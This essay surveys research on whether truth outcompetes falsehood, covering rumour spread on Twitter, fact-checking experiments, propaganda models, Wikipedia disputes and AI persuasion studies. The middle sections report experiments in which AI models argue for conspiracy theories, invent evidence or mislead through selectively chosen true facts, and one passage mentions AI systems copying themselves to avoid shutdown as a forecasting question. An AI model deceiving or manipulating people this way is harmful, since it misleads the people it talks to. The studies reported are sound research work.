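The people who spread false stories had fewer followers on average, so audience size doesn't explain why those stories spread more. Automated accounts don't explain it either, since they spread true and false stories about equally. False stories were more novel, meaning they differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. In *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*, Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021) found that emotional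 wording helps explain why true and false rumours spread differently. These findings fit the old complaint that a liar can invent whatever people will find most interesting.

Vosoughi and colleagues' sample contains only stories that someone thought worth checking. To test whether this skewed the results, they had three students check 13,240 other cascades that no fact-checking organisation had examined, and found nearly the same pattern. But these were also rumours, which a computer program had picked out. An accurate weather forecast or football score would probably not appear in either sample. The study therefore shows that false rumours spread further than true ones, but not whether the same holds for information in general.

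Juul and Ugander (2021) re-examined the same data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*. Vosoughi and colleagues had reported that false stories spread farther, faster, deeper and more broadly than true ones. Depth is the number of steps in the longest chain of retweets, and breadth is the largest number of people at any one step. Cascades that reach more people are usually deeper and broader, whatever they are about, so Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades of the same size. The differences in structure almost entirely disappeared.

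False stories do reach more people than true ones, apparently because each person who sees one is more likely to pass it on. The evidence that they also travel through longer chains of friends mostly doesn't hold up. The finding about reach is also more reliable because researchers can count the people who shared a story without knowing who got it from whom. Tracing the chains requires guessing, since Twitter credits every retweet to the original poster. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that these guesses can introduce large errors.

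A small difference in how readily people share a story can make a big difference to its reach. Suppose each share of a true story leads to 0.5 further shares on average, and each share of a false one to 0.85, which is 70% more. If each share leads to an average of *R* further shares, the expected total, including the first share, is 1/(1 − *R*). The true story will get 2 shares on average, and the false one 6.7.

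By the same arithmetic, a note that appeared at once and cut sharing of the false story by 46% would lower *R* from 0.85 to 0.46 and shrink the average cascade by about 72%, from 6.7 shares to 1.9. The reduction was only 9% in the earlier example, where the note came after most people had seen the post. In *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, a talk on this work, Juul likewise concludes that efforts to limit false news should aim to make people less likely to pass it on.

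These studies compare false stories with true ones. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* instead compares false stories with their refutations, during the French presidential election of 2017. Users shared each false story 27.3 times on average and each refutation 7.1 times. The researchers used a list compiled by the newspaper Le Monde and may have missed refutations published elsewhere. They found only 4,888 shares of links to false stories among 60 million tweets, or about one in 12,000. Either users rarely shared false stories during the campaign or the list omitted many of them.

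### Whether people believe a correction

In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021), the political scientists Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood report 28 experiments run at the same time in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Some participants read a false claim, others read the claim followed by a fact-check, and a control group read neither. On a five-point scale, the fact-checks reduced false beliefs by at least 0.59 points, while the false claims alone increased them by less than 0.07. Most of the fact-checks' effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

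Corrections had about eight times as much effect as the falsehoods, but this may exaggerate the advantage of truth. Many participants had probably heard the false claims before, or already found them plausible, so one more exposure had little further effect. Everyone in the relevant group also saw the fact-check, which seldom happens outside an experiment.

Correcting a belief may not change an opinion based on it. Porter and Wood, working with Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, also tested fact-checks of Donald Trump's statements during the 2016 US presidential campaign. People came away with more accurate beliefs about crime and unemployment, but they liked Trump as much as before.

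Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch's *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (2019) reports six experiments, with 1,773 people, on what happens when an expert faces a science denier. Participants followed a discussion in which someone argued against, for example, vaccination. They were least willing to vaccinate when nobody replied. Two kinds of reply reduced the damage. If the denier said that vaccines were not completely safe, the expert could describe their safety record or point out that the denier was demanding the impossible, since no medical product is completely safe.

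Schmid and Betsch found that experts can reduce the harm a science denier does in a public discussion by correcting the facts or by exposing the denier's rhetorical techniques. Neither reply undid all of the harm, and using both together worked no better than using one. Exposing techniques is more reusable, because deniers use the same few on many subjects, so an expert who learns to recognise them doesn't have to research every claim from scratch. Schmid and Betsch advise experts to take part unless their refusal would get the discussion cancelled.

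People who already believe a conspiracy theory are harder to persuade with a general fact-check, since their reasons for believing it differ. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

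This reduces the effort of refuting falsehoods, because the AI wrote a new refutation for each person in minutes. But the AI depends on earlier work by people, especially when the theory is new. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes giving an AI a list of claims about a recent event that others had already investigated and refuted, and recommends including only claims with published refutations. The AI can then use the same investigation in every conversation.

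### The same AI on both sides

These experiments show that corrections work, but not that truth has an advantage, because the researchers didn't give the false side an equally good advocate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) gave it one in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, meaning they rated its likelihood between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned them to a conversation with an AI that argued either for the theory or against it. Fact-checking software judged 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth. The AI was allowed to invent evidence except where noted in the table.

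| AI system | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the true side had no detectable advantage in average belief. The three newer models moved people by about 20 points in each direction, which suggests that a more capable advocate may help both sides equally. People also rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted the theory. This may be partly because they had chosen theories they half believed, so an AI arguing against the theory was also arguing against them.

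The true side produced more large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory shifted their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The false side tended to persuade many people slightly, while the true side persuaded a smaller number to abandon the theory almost completely.

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and had no clear effect on how well it refuted them. Some of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which it didn't argue for the theory as instructed, often because the accurate facts it collected led it to argue against the theory instead. Counting only conversations where it followed instructions, truth's advantage was about 3 points.

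An advocate who can't lie can still mislead. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations in which the AI promoted a theory, belief in it rose by 5.1 to 11.5 points, depending on the experiment. The AI chose suggestive facts and left out the context, which psychologists call paltering. A fact-checker who examines one sentence at a time will find nothing to correct. Williams expects this kind of persuasion from a market in rationalizations.

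GPT-5.2 mostly wouldn't promote the theories, even when the researchers told it to and allowed it to make things up. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused in 15.6%. On average, people who talked to it under these instructions believed their theory 14 points less afterwards. This gives truth a large advantage, but only because OpenAI's model declined to argue for the other side, and a liar may be able to use a different model.

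In the last experiment, the researchers also asked people to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. Truth had a clear advantage on this measure. After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would publish a supporting post fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish an opposing post rose by 22. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance. After Gemini argued for it, that share rose by about 4 points.

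This seems to conflict with the finding that Twitter users share false rumours more than true ones. One possible explanation is that people are more cautious when writing a post in their own name about something they know to be a conspiracy theory than when retweeting a surprising story they have just seen. The posts in the experiment were also imaginary, because the researchers thought it unethical to encourage people to publish false claims.

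Immediately after each conversation in which an AI promoted a theory, the researchers had a second AI rebut the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This is encouraging, but the participants had just learned that the AI might have lied to them, and they got the correction within minutes. Someone who met the same arguments online might not see a rebuttal for weeks, if ever.

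In all of these conversations, the advocate had no opponent. In the Covid experiment described earlier, facing an opponent lowered a dishonest AI's success rate much more than an honest one's. So the result is a fair guide to what happens when people hear only one side, as they often do online, but not when both sides argue in front of them.

### Many claims, fewer of them true

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes AI systems persuasive. They had 19 models try to change the minds of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, and checked more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims.

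The most persuasive approach was to offer a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When a 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the combination of methods that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be the most persuasive, the AI made 22 claims per conversation, and about 30% were inaccurate.

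This resembles a Gish gallop, but the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. After the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, models that made more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. They also told one model to use fabricated information, and it persuaded people no better than before. That test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

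Inventing evidence gains little in some debates, but the accuracy instruction greatly weakened the case for conspiracy theories, probably because the questions differ. Someone arguing for or against higher taxes can find dozens of true facts that help, so lies add little. Someone arguing that the government controls people's behaviour with aircraft trails will soon run out of true facts. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, between 23% and 27% of GPT-4o's claims for the theories were false when it was free to invent them. Insisting on accuracy would then help the true side most on questions where the facts are one-sided, as Aristotle's argument would predict.

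The effects can also fade. One month after people talked to GPT-4o about politics, 36% to 42% of the change in their opinions remained. In the 2024 study of conspiracy believers, the whole effect lasted for two months. If true persuasion lasted longer than false persuasion, truth would have an advantage that would not show up in same-day tests. But the two studies differ in subject as well as method, and political opinions are often neither true nor false. Nobody has directly compared how long true and false persuasion last, because that would mean leaving people with false beliefs for weeks.

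## Whether truth wins in the long run

Defenders of free speech often concede that lies win many exchanges and claim only that truth wins in the end. Even Swift, who complained that truth limps after falsehood, expected it to arrive. Experiments that last an hour or a month are too short to test whether truth wins in the end.

### Mill, Holmes and Peirce

Some people in Mill's time argued that persecuting new opinions does no lasting harm, because truth always survives persecution. In *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill replied that history is full of truths that persecutors put down. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities crushed it every time. He thought Protestantism would probably have vanished from England if Queen Mary had lived longer.

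Mill held that truth's real advantage is that people can rediscover it. Persecutors may extinguish a true opinion several times, but over the ages others will find it again, until it reappears in a tolerant period and gains enough followers to survive.

A suppressed truth could take a very long time to return. Suppose that in each generation there is a 20% chance that someone rediscovers it, and a 10% chance that the authorities leave that person alone. The truth then has a 2% chance per generation of being re-established, and it would take about 34 generations, or 850 years, to reach an even chance. If the authorities were tolerant half the time, seven generations would be enough.

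Mill's argument also works only for truths that people can rediscover. If every book on optics were burned, anyone with a prism could start over, but nobody could work out who forged a will once the only evidence was burned. Errors such as astrology can also return, so rediscovery favours truth only where people who examine the evidence keep arriving at it. Mill's examples are religious, and a Catholic might describe the same events as the repeated defeat of an error.

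Holmes wrote in his *Abrams* dissent that "time has upset many fighting faiths." That is a good reason not to be too sure of one's own beliefs, but it doesn't show that truth wins, since one false faith may have replaced another.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made the strongest claim in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878). He defined the truth as the opinion that everyone who investigates is fated to reach in the end. His example was the speed of light, which astronomers and physicists measured in several unrelated ways. Their results might differ at first, but they converged as each method improved.

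On Peirce's definition, people who investigate for long enough will eventually agree on the truth. But he conceded that human perversity could delay agreement indefinitely, and that everyone might even accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the human race lasted. So someone could accept his definition and still expect a particular falsehood to be believed until humanity ends.

### What would count against the claim

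The claim that truth eventually wins can't be proved false unless it comes with a time limit. Whenever a falsehood prevails, its critics can say that truth needs more time.

Looking at history doesn't solve the problem, because we mostly know about the truths that won. Suppose that past generations discovered and argued over 100 truths, of which 60 prevailed, 25 vanished without a trace, and 15 lost to falsehoods that everyone still believes. A historian would find 75 settled disputes and think that truth had won them all, because she would believe the 15 falsehoods herself and have no record of the 25 lost truths.

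A researcher could better test whether truth wins in the long run by using evidence that the original argument could not have influenced, such as a DNA test on an old blood sample or a company's private files. Researchers can also choose a question and a date in advance, then check on that date who was right.

In the earlier example of verdicts that people reopen every ten years, the long-run result depended on whether errors were easier to reverse than truths. Anyone who claims that truth wins in the long run should therefore be able to say roughly how long errors last in a given field and how often people abandon something true.

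### Communities that share their results

Modellers can avoid the historian's problem by deciding what is true before they start. In 1998 the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal modelled people who repeatedly choose between two actions and learn from their own results and their neighbours'. If infinitely many people stand in a line and each sees only the two people beside them, the group is certain to find the better action, under mild assumptions about their starting beliefs. If everyone can also see the same few people, whom Bala and Goyal call a royal family, a run of misleading results in that family can permanently mislead the whole population.

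Zollman applied the model to scientists in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). Suppose four researchers put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two who think the new one is probably better try it, and the other two work on the old one. The new treatment is in fact better, but both tests go slightly against it, which has a 16% chance.

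If the four share their results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. All four then prefer the old treatment, and since working on it reveals nothing about the new one, they never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about the other test, she would still have thought the new treatment 56% likely to be better and tested it again.

Zollman then simulated small groups thousands of times. Groups in which everyone saw all the results were less likely to settle on the better treatment than groups in a ring, where each researcher saw only two others' results. Among networks of six researchers, the chance of success ranged from a little over 80% to nearly 90%, but the most reliable networks generally took several times as long as the fastest.

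Sharing less information helps only when the question is hard, meaning that there are few researchers, small studies or treatments that differ little. In his 2025 survey of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman reports laboratory experiments in which limiting what people could see of each other's work sometimes helped a group solve difficult problems. He adds that many of the models' predictions remain untested.

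The way scientists communicate may also affect which theories the public favours. *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake* (Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers, 2025) presents a model in which the public was less likely to favour the correct theory when unbiased scientists were highly connected.

### A propagandist who fabricates nothing

Everyone in Zollman's model wants the right answer. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) adds a propagandist who doesn't. Scientists test a new treatment against an old one that works 50% of the time. Policymakers do no research and hear only from some of the scientists and from the propagandist, who forwards every study in which the new treatment did badly and no others.

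Suppose the new treatment works 55% of the time and the scientists have 1,000 patients to test it on. The number of studies the propagandist can use depends on how the scientists divide the patients among studies.

| Patients per study | Number of studies | Chance that a study shows fewer than half successes | Studies the propagandist can expect to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 26% | 26 |
| 100 | 10 | 13% | 1 |
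| 1,000 | 1 | under 0.1% | 0 |

Suppose the scientists run the 100 small studies, and a policymaker reads 20 of them. These cover 200 patients, and the treatment works for about 110. The propagandist then sends her his 26 studies, which cover 260 patients, where it worked for only about 91. In total she has seen about 201 successes in 460 cases, or 44%. If she takes this evidence at face value and considers only whether the treatment works 55% or 45% of the time, it favours the wrong answer, 45%, by more than 100,000 to 1.

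Every study the policymaker read was real and competently done. If scientists run another 100 small studies and she still reads only 20, she is worse off, because the propagandist now has about 52 studies to send her. Weatherall and colleagues find that policymakers do better when they listen to more scientists, when the treatment's benefit is larger and when the studies are bigger.

A propagandist with a research budget can run his own studies and publish only the ones that suit him, which works best if each study is as small as possible. With 1,000 patients, he could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish about 450 failures and none of the successes. But forwarding other people's studies is cheaper and harder to detect.

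The policymaker could protect herself if she knew how many studies there were. A treatment that worked only 45% of the time would give the propagandist about 50 unfavourable studies in every 100, so receiving 26 is evidence that the treatment works. The shrewd judge in Milgrom and Roberts's model reasons the same way, learning from what a party leaves out. Registers of medical trials make this reasoning easier, because researchers have to list a trial before they know its result.

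Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tries to be fair by always reporting one study from each side. Among the ten-patient studies, the favourable ones average 6.8 successes and the unfavourable ones 3.5, so the average success rate in a pair is about 51%. Readers still move towards the truth, but only about a quarter as fast as if the journalist had picked two studies at random. An adversarial trial similarly gives both sides a hearing however much evidence each has, which may be one reason it suits some disputes better than others.

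When a propagandist is winning, he gains more ground the longer scientists take to agree. A sparse network, which slows agreement, could therefore help scientists reach the truth while making the public less likely to reach it.

### How long it has taken

Weatherall and colleagues based their propagandist on the American tobacco industry. In December 1952 Reader's Digest, then the world's most widely read publication, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". A year later, after researchers had shown that cigarette tar gave mice cancer, the heads of six tobacco companies agreed to use science to counter the evidence. The committee they set up sent a pamphlet stressing favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers, although the industry's own research had already linked smoking to disease.

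The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and the share did not fall below 15% until the late 2010s. The truth did win, but millions of people died in the meantime. The delay can't be attributed to propaganda alone, because smoking is addictive and was part of everyday life, and tobacco companies gave money to politicians. Weatherall and colleagues accept that a model can't show what caused the delay, but they think theirs strengthens the historical evidence that selective publicity was an important cause.

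Scientists may also be slow to give up an established view. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) by studying the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. After a scientist died, collaborators published less in that scientist's field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published more. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

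Their study supports part of Planck's remark. Outsiders seem to have stayed away while the leading scientist was alive, so they probably never made arguments that might have corrected the field. But a highly cited paper isn't necessarily true, and the results don't show that the dead scientists were wrong.

Public opinion can lag far behind expert opinion. Most biologists accepted that species descend from earlier species within about twenty years of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). In surveys by Jon Miller and colleagues, the share of American adults who agreed that humans developed from earlier species of animals was 45% in 1985, 40% in 2005 and 54% in 2019. Miller and colleagues attribute the recent rise partly to more people going to university and studying science there, and partly to a decline in religious fundamentalism.

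In 2005, nearly 150 years after Darwin published his theory, acceptance of evolution was falling. The decline shows how little the claim that truth wins in the long run predicts about any one lifetime, though it doesn't refute the claim.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

People who follow an argument closely for weeks may also barely change their minds. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 22 people discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

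Eleven of the participants were worried specialists. The other eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Over eight weeks the participants read, wrote and talked by video. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|
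| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% |

Even this small movement was not all due to the discussion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the estimates moved so little.

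The study can't show whether truth has an advantage, because nobody knows the right answer yet. It was also small, and the participants were trying to understand each other rather than win. But it shows that capable people can spend weeks on a question and still give estimates more than a hundredfold apart. A sound argument may have failed to persuade the other side.

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions whose answers would change people's minds about AI risk by 2030. One of the best was whether evaluators would discover that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps but would respond to a demonstration, while the worried participants would be reassured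 if years went by without one.

The groups disagreed less about the distant future. The worried group put the risk of a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, and waiting should help to settle it.

### What makes errors easier to dislodge

The sceptics' demand for a demonstration fits Peirce's principle that no argument can reveal a wholly new fact without new evidence. Long debates about the same evidence tend to stall once each side has heard the other's case. The dispute over what stars are made of ended when astronomers learned to analyse starlight. New evidence is most useful when both sides agree beforehand on what it would show. In the AI study, different questions mostly mattered most to each group, so settling one group's question would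 often not have changed the other group's view.

Agreement is also better evidence when people reach it independently. In Zollman's example, a bag contains either mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and announcing which colour they think is more common. You are fourth and draw two blues and a red, but the three people before you have all said "red".

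The first person said "red", so they must have drawn at least two reds. That already cancels or outweighs your evidence, so you sensibly say "red" too. Everyone after you reasons the same way. A thousand people may then agree based on little more than the first person's three marbles, and all be wrong. This happens in laboratory groups, though some people ignore the others and go by their own marbles, which helps everyone who comes later.

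The participants in the AI study might have been vulnerable to the same problem. For both groups, one of the most informative signs would be whether their own peers changed their minds. Relying on this sign makes sense if the peers have learned something new, but not if they are all taking cues from each other.

The evidence against smoking was much harder to discredit. In 1950, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain published separate studies of lung cancer patients, and both pointed to cigarettes. The mouse experiments then supported the same conclusion by a different method. A propagandist can question each study, but it is harder to explain why unrelated teams keep making the same mistake.

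People also give up errors faster when the errors harm them. A life insurer that thinks smoking is harmless will lose money on smokers, and a competitor that knows the risk will take its healthy customers. A company that breeds crops or develops antibiotics has to take evolution into account. Most other people can be wrong about evolution for a lifetime without noticing any harm, while changing their minds might upset their family or their church.

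Accepting the truth sometimes costs money. Tobacco companies had a financial reason to resist the evidence that smoking causes cancer for as long as people kept buying cigarettes. Lawsuits eventually changed that, and in the 1990s they also exposed internal documents showing what the industry had known about its product. By then the public had been arguing about cigarettes and cancer for more than forty years.

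## Wikipedia: articles made by editors who disagree

Wikipedia keeps nearly every edit and comment, which makes it easier to see how errors get corrected or why they last than in most long public arguments, where the record is patchy. Anyone can edit the encyclopedia, and its editors are both the advocates and the judges. People who disagree about abortion or homeopathy have to settle on one article about the subject, and no outsider decides between them.

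### How editors settle a dispute

Suppose an editor adds a sentence to the article on Margaret Thatcher and other editors object. Steinsson (2023), in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, describes what usually happens:

1. Someone reverts the change, which restores the earlier version.
2. The editors argue on the article's talk page. The earlier version stays until they reach a consensus, which usually means about two thirds in favour, with reasons that fit Wikipedia's rules.
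3. If they can't agree, they ask for opinions on a noticeboard that editors from the rest of the site read.
4. If they keep reverting each other, they can go to the administrators or to the Arbitration Committee, a body of 13 to 18 people. Editors elect both.

Administrators and arbitrators can ban people from a subject or lock a page, but they mainly judge behaviour and leave the article's content to the other editors. A change needs about two-thirds support, so a minority can block it and keep the existing text, whether or not that text is true.

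Editors must also follow three content rules. An article must present the significant views in reliable sources fairly and in proportion. Readers must be able to check that its information comes from such a source. Editors may not add their own research, so a physicist who finds a mistake that every textbook repeats can't correct the article until a reliable source has published the correction.

The rules therefore require editors to report what reliable sources say, which may not be what is true. This makes disputes easier to settle, because it takes less expertise to check what a newspaper said than whether it was right. But editors then argue about which sources are reliable. Steinsson gives the example of a claim that the New York Times calls a conspiracy theory and the New York Post does not. When editors treated the two papers alike, an article would attribute one view to each. Now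 that they rate the Times as reliable and the Post as unreliable, the article can simply call the claim a conspiracy theory.

### How accurate the articles are

In December 2005 the journal Nature reported that it had asked experts to review science articles from Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica without telling them which was which. In 42 pairs of articles, the reviewers found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica. They found four serious errors in each encyclopedia's articles.

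Britannica demanded a retraction. It objected that Nature had sent reviewers excerpts, and in some cases text that wasn't from the encyclopedia, and had counted the reviewers' complaints as errors without checking them. Nature refused. Many people remember the result as a tie, although Wikipedia had about a third more mistakes even by Nature's count.

Later comparisons produced conflicting results. In 2008 Lucy Holman Rector checked nine history articles and found Wikipedia about 80% accurate, compared with at least 95% for other reference works. In 2014 Jona Kräenbring and colleagues found that Wikipedia's information on 100 drugs agreed with pharmacology textbooks 99.7% of the time but covered only 84% of their content.

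These studies are small, and they cover subjects where experts mostly agree. A match with a textbook shows only that Wikipedia's editors have reported the experts faithfully, so if the textbook is wrong, the article will usually be wrong too.

### Political slant

On political subjects, researchers often have no agreed answer to check an article against, so they measure its slant instead. Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, compared 3,918 pairs of articles on US politics from the June 2012 versions of Wikipedia and Britannica. They used a list of 1,000 phrases that one American party uses more than the other, such as "death tax", which Republicans tend to say where Democrats say "estate tax". An article's slant is negative if it leans towards Democratic phrases and positive if it leans towards Republican ones, and its bias is the size of the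 slant in either direction.

Wikipedia and Britannica both leaned Democratic, Wikipedia more so, and Wikipedia's articles were also more biased. Much of the difference came from length. Wikipedia's articles averaged 4,113 words and Britannica's 1,778, and a longer article has room for more partisan phrases. Per word, Wikipedia was slightly closer to neutral.

Greenstein and Zhu found that Wikipedia articles with more revisions were less biased, and that the most heavily revised were about as neutral as Britannica's, but the effect was weak. Twice as many revisions went with 0.01 less bias, while twice the length went with 0.02 more, so an article twice as long would need about four times as many revisions to be equally neutral. The average article had 1,924 revisions, which was not enough to match Britannica's neutrality. The study compared different articles on a single date, so it doesn't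 show that any article became more neutral over time.

An article can become neutral in this sense without any editor changing their mind. Greenstein and Zhu cite an earlier study in which opposing camps fought over Wikipedia's coverage of gun control. Neither side persuaded the other, and they settled on wording for each point of view. A neutral article can also be inaccurate, because one that uses both parties' phrases equally is likely to be accurate only if both parties are equally right.

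More recent measurements use language software, and their results depend on what the software counts. In 2024 David Rozado reported that Wikipedia tended to use somewhat more negative language about right-wing public figures than about left-wing ones. This difference may not be bias, since an accurate biography of a politician convicted of fraud will contain more negative words than one of a politician who wasn't. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) report in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* that earlier studies found Wikipedia mostly neutral overall, but less so in political articles.

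### Whether disagreement improves an article

Mill thought that people on opposite sides correct each other's mistakes. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) tested a similar idea in *The wisdom of polarized crowds* by comparing articles with politically mixed editors to articles with politically similar ones. The final analysis covers 205,744 articles on politics, social issues and science.

The researchers inferred each editor's politics from how much text the editor had added to Wikipedia's pages on American conservatism and on American liberalism. Scores ranged from close to −1 for someone who wrote only for the liberal pages to close to +1 for someone who wrote only for the conservative pages, with editors who contributed little to either near 0. They measured a group's polarisation by the variance of its members' scores. For example, a group with two editors at −0.5 and two at +0.5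 has a variance of 0.25, while a group with four editors at +0.5 has a variance of zero.

This assumes that people write about the side they support. *Finding Wisdom in Politically Polarized Crowds*, an account by one of the researchers, says many Wikipedia editors expected the opposite, with liberals correcting conservative pages and conservatives correcting liberal ones. To check, the team surveyed editors about their party allegiance. The 2017 draft of *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* reports a correlation of 0.35 between the scores and the survey answers, based on only 28 people. That accounts for about an eighth of the variation, so the scores are a rough guide at best. However, random errors in the scores would normally hide a real effect rather than create a false one.

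More polarised groups produced higher-rated articles in all three subjects, and the link was strongest in politics. Articles typically differ in polarisation by about 0.05 units, and a rise of that size increases a political article's odds of a higher rating by about 16%. The draft reports that the odds multiply by about 19, but that is for a rise of one full unit, far more than articles typically differ. Across all the articles, the correlation between polarisation and quality was about 0.15.

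"Quality" here means Wikipedia's own grades, which run from "stub" to "featured article". When the researchers wrote, the hydrogen article was featured, the one on climate change had a B and the one on afternoon tea had a C. Volunteers haven't graded every article, so the team used a program that predicts the grade from the text. It predicts the exact grade 63% of the time and is within one grade 91% of the time. Teplitskiy told Nautilus that the grades reflect how readable, comprehensive and well sourced an article is. An article could meet these criteria and still be wrong, so the study doesn't show that mixed groups write more accurate articles.

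Talk pages suggest why arguing might help. The most polarised groups covered a slightly narrower range of topics there than the least polarised, but used a much wider vocabulary to discuss them. They argued more, insulted each other less and cited Wikipedia's rules more often. The editors who described the most bitter conflicts tended to be working alone to correct an article that a like-minded group controlled, and these conflicts often ended in bans.

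The researchers couldn't assign editors to articles at random. They controlled for article length and the numbers of edits and editors, but good articles may still attract editors from both sides, instead of mixed teams making articles better. Editors who keep working with opponents may also be unusually patient. Teplitskiy suggests in the University of Chicago's *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds* that Wikipedia's well-known commitment to consensus may draw in people who are willing to cooperate.

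### When the losing side leaves

In his history of Wikipedia, Steinsson gives a different reason for the site's improvement. He studied the opening sections of 63 articles on subjects linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories and extremism, from 2001 to 2020, and rated how each one treated the fringe view. His five-point scale ran from presenting the view as normal, without criticism, to stating in Wikipedia's own voice that it was false.

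In its early years, the article on homeopathy described what advocates and critics said and took no side. By 2020 its first line called homeopathy pseudoscientific. Older articles generally moved in this direction, newer ones tended to start out critical, and none of the 63 became more favorable to the fringe view. The scale gives higher scores to articles that firmly reject the fringe view, so it is a good measure of reliability only where that view is false, as with homeopathy.

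The neutrality rule didn't change much in this time, but editors came to interpret it differently. Steinsson traces the change to the results of early disputes. In cases on climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006, arbitrators mostly punished editors on the fringe side, officially for their behaviour. New guidelines on reliable sources (2005), fringe theories (2007) and medical sources (2008) gave editors on the other side more rules to cite.

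Each defeat for the fringe side made its next one more likely. Experienced editors know the rules better and are more likely to become administrators, and the fringe side kept losing its experienced editors. The larger side also has an advantage because Wikipedia limits how often one person may revert a page in a day. Four editors can each revert an opponent once without breaking the rule, but the opponent breaks it by reverting all four of them. Many on the losing side left, some adapted, and others broke the rules and were banned. By 2017, when editors voted to stop using the Daily Mail, a British tabloid, as a source of facts, many of the people who had blocked similar proposals had gone.

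A small lead can grow quickly in this way, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a dispute divides 100 editors 60 to 40, and each year 5% of the winning side and 20% of the losing side leave. After two years the winners have 68% of those who remain, enough for the two-thirds majority that a consensus usually requires. After ten years they have 89%.

The change can't be a reaction to the political upheavals of 2016, because it began long before, and Steinsson thinks new editors are unlikely to have caused it, because newcomers usually have to adapt to the existing rules or leave. But he puts conservatives in the same camp as supporters of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, so the editors who left included some whose views weren't fringe. One of them, who had made about 65,000 edits, complained that administrators treated editors unequally because of their politics. Losing editors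 from this camp may have improved the articles on homeopathy and made the articles on American politics more one-sided.

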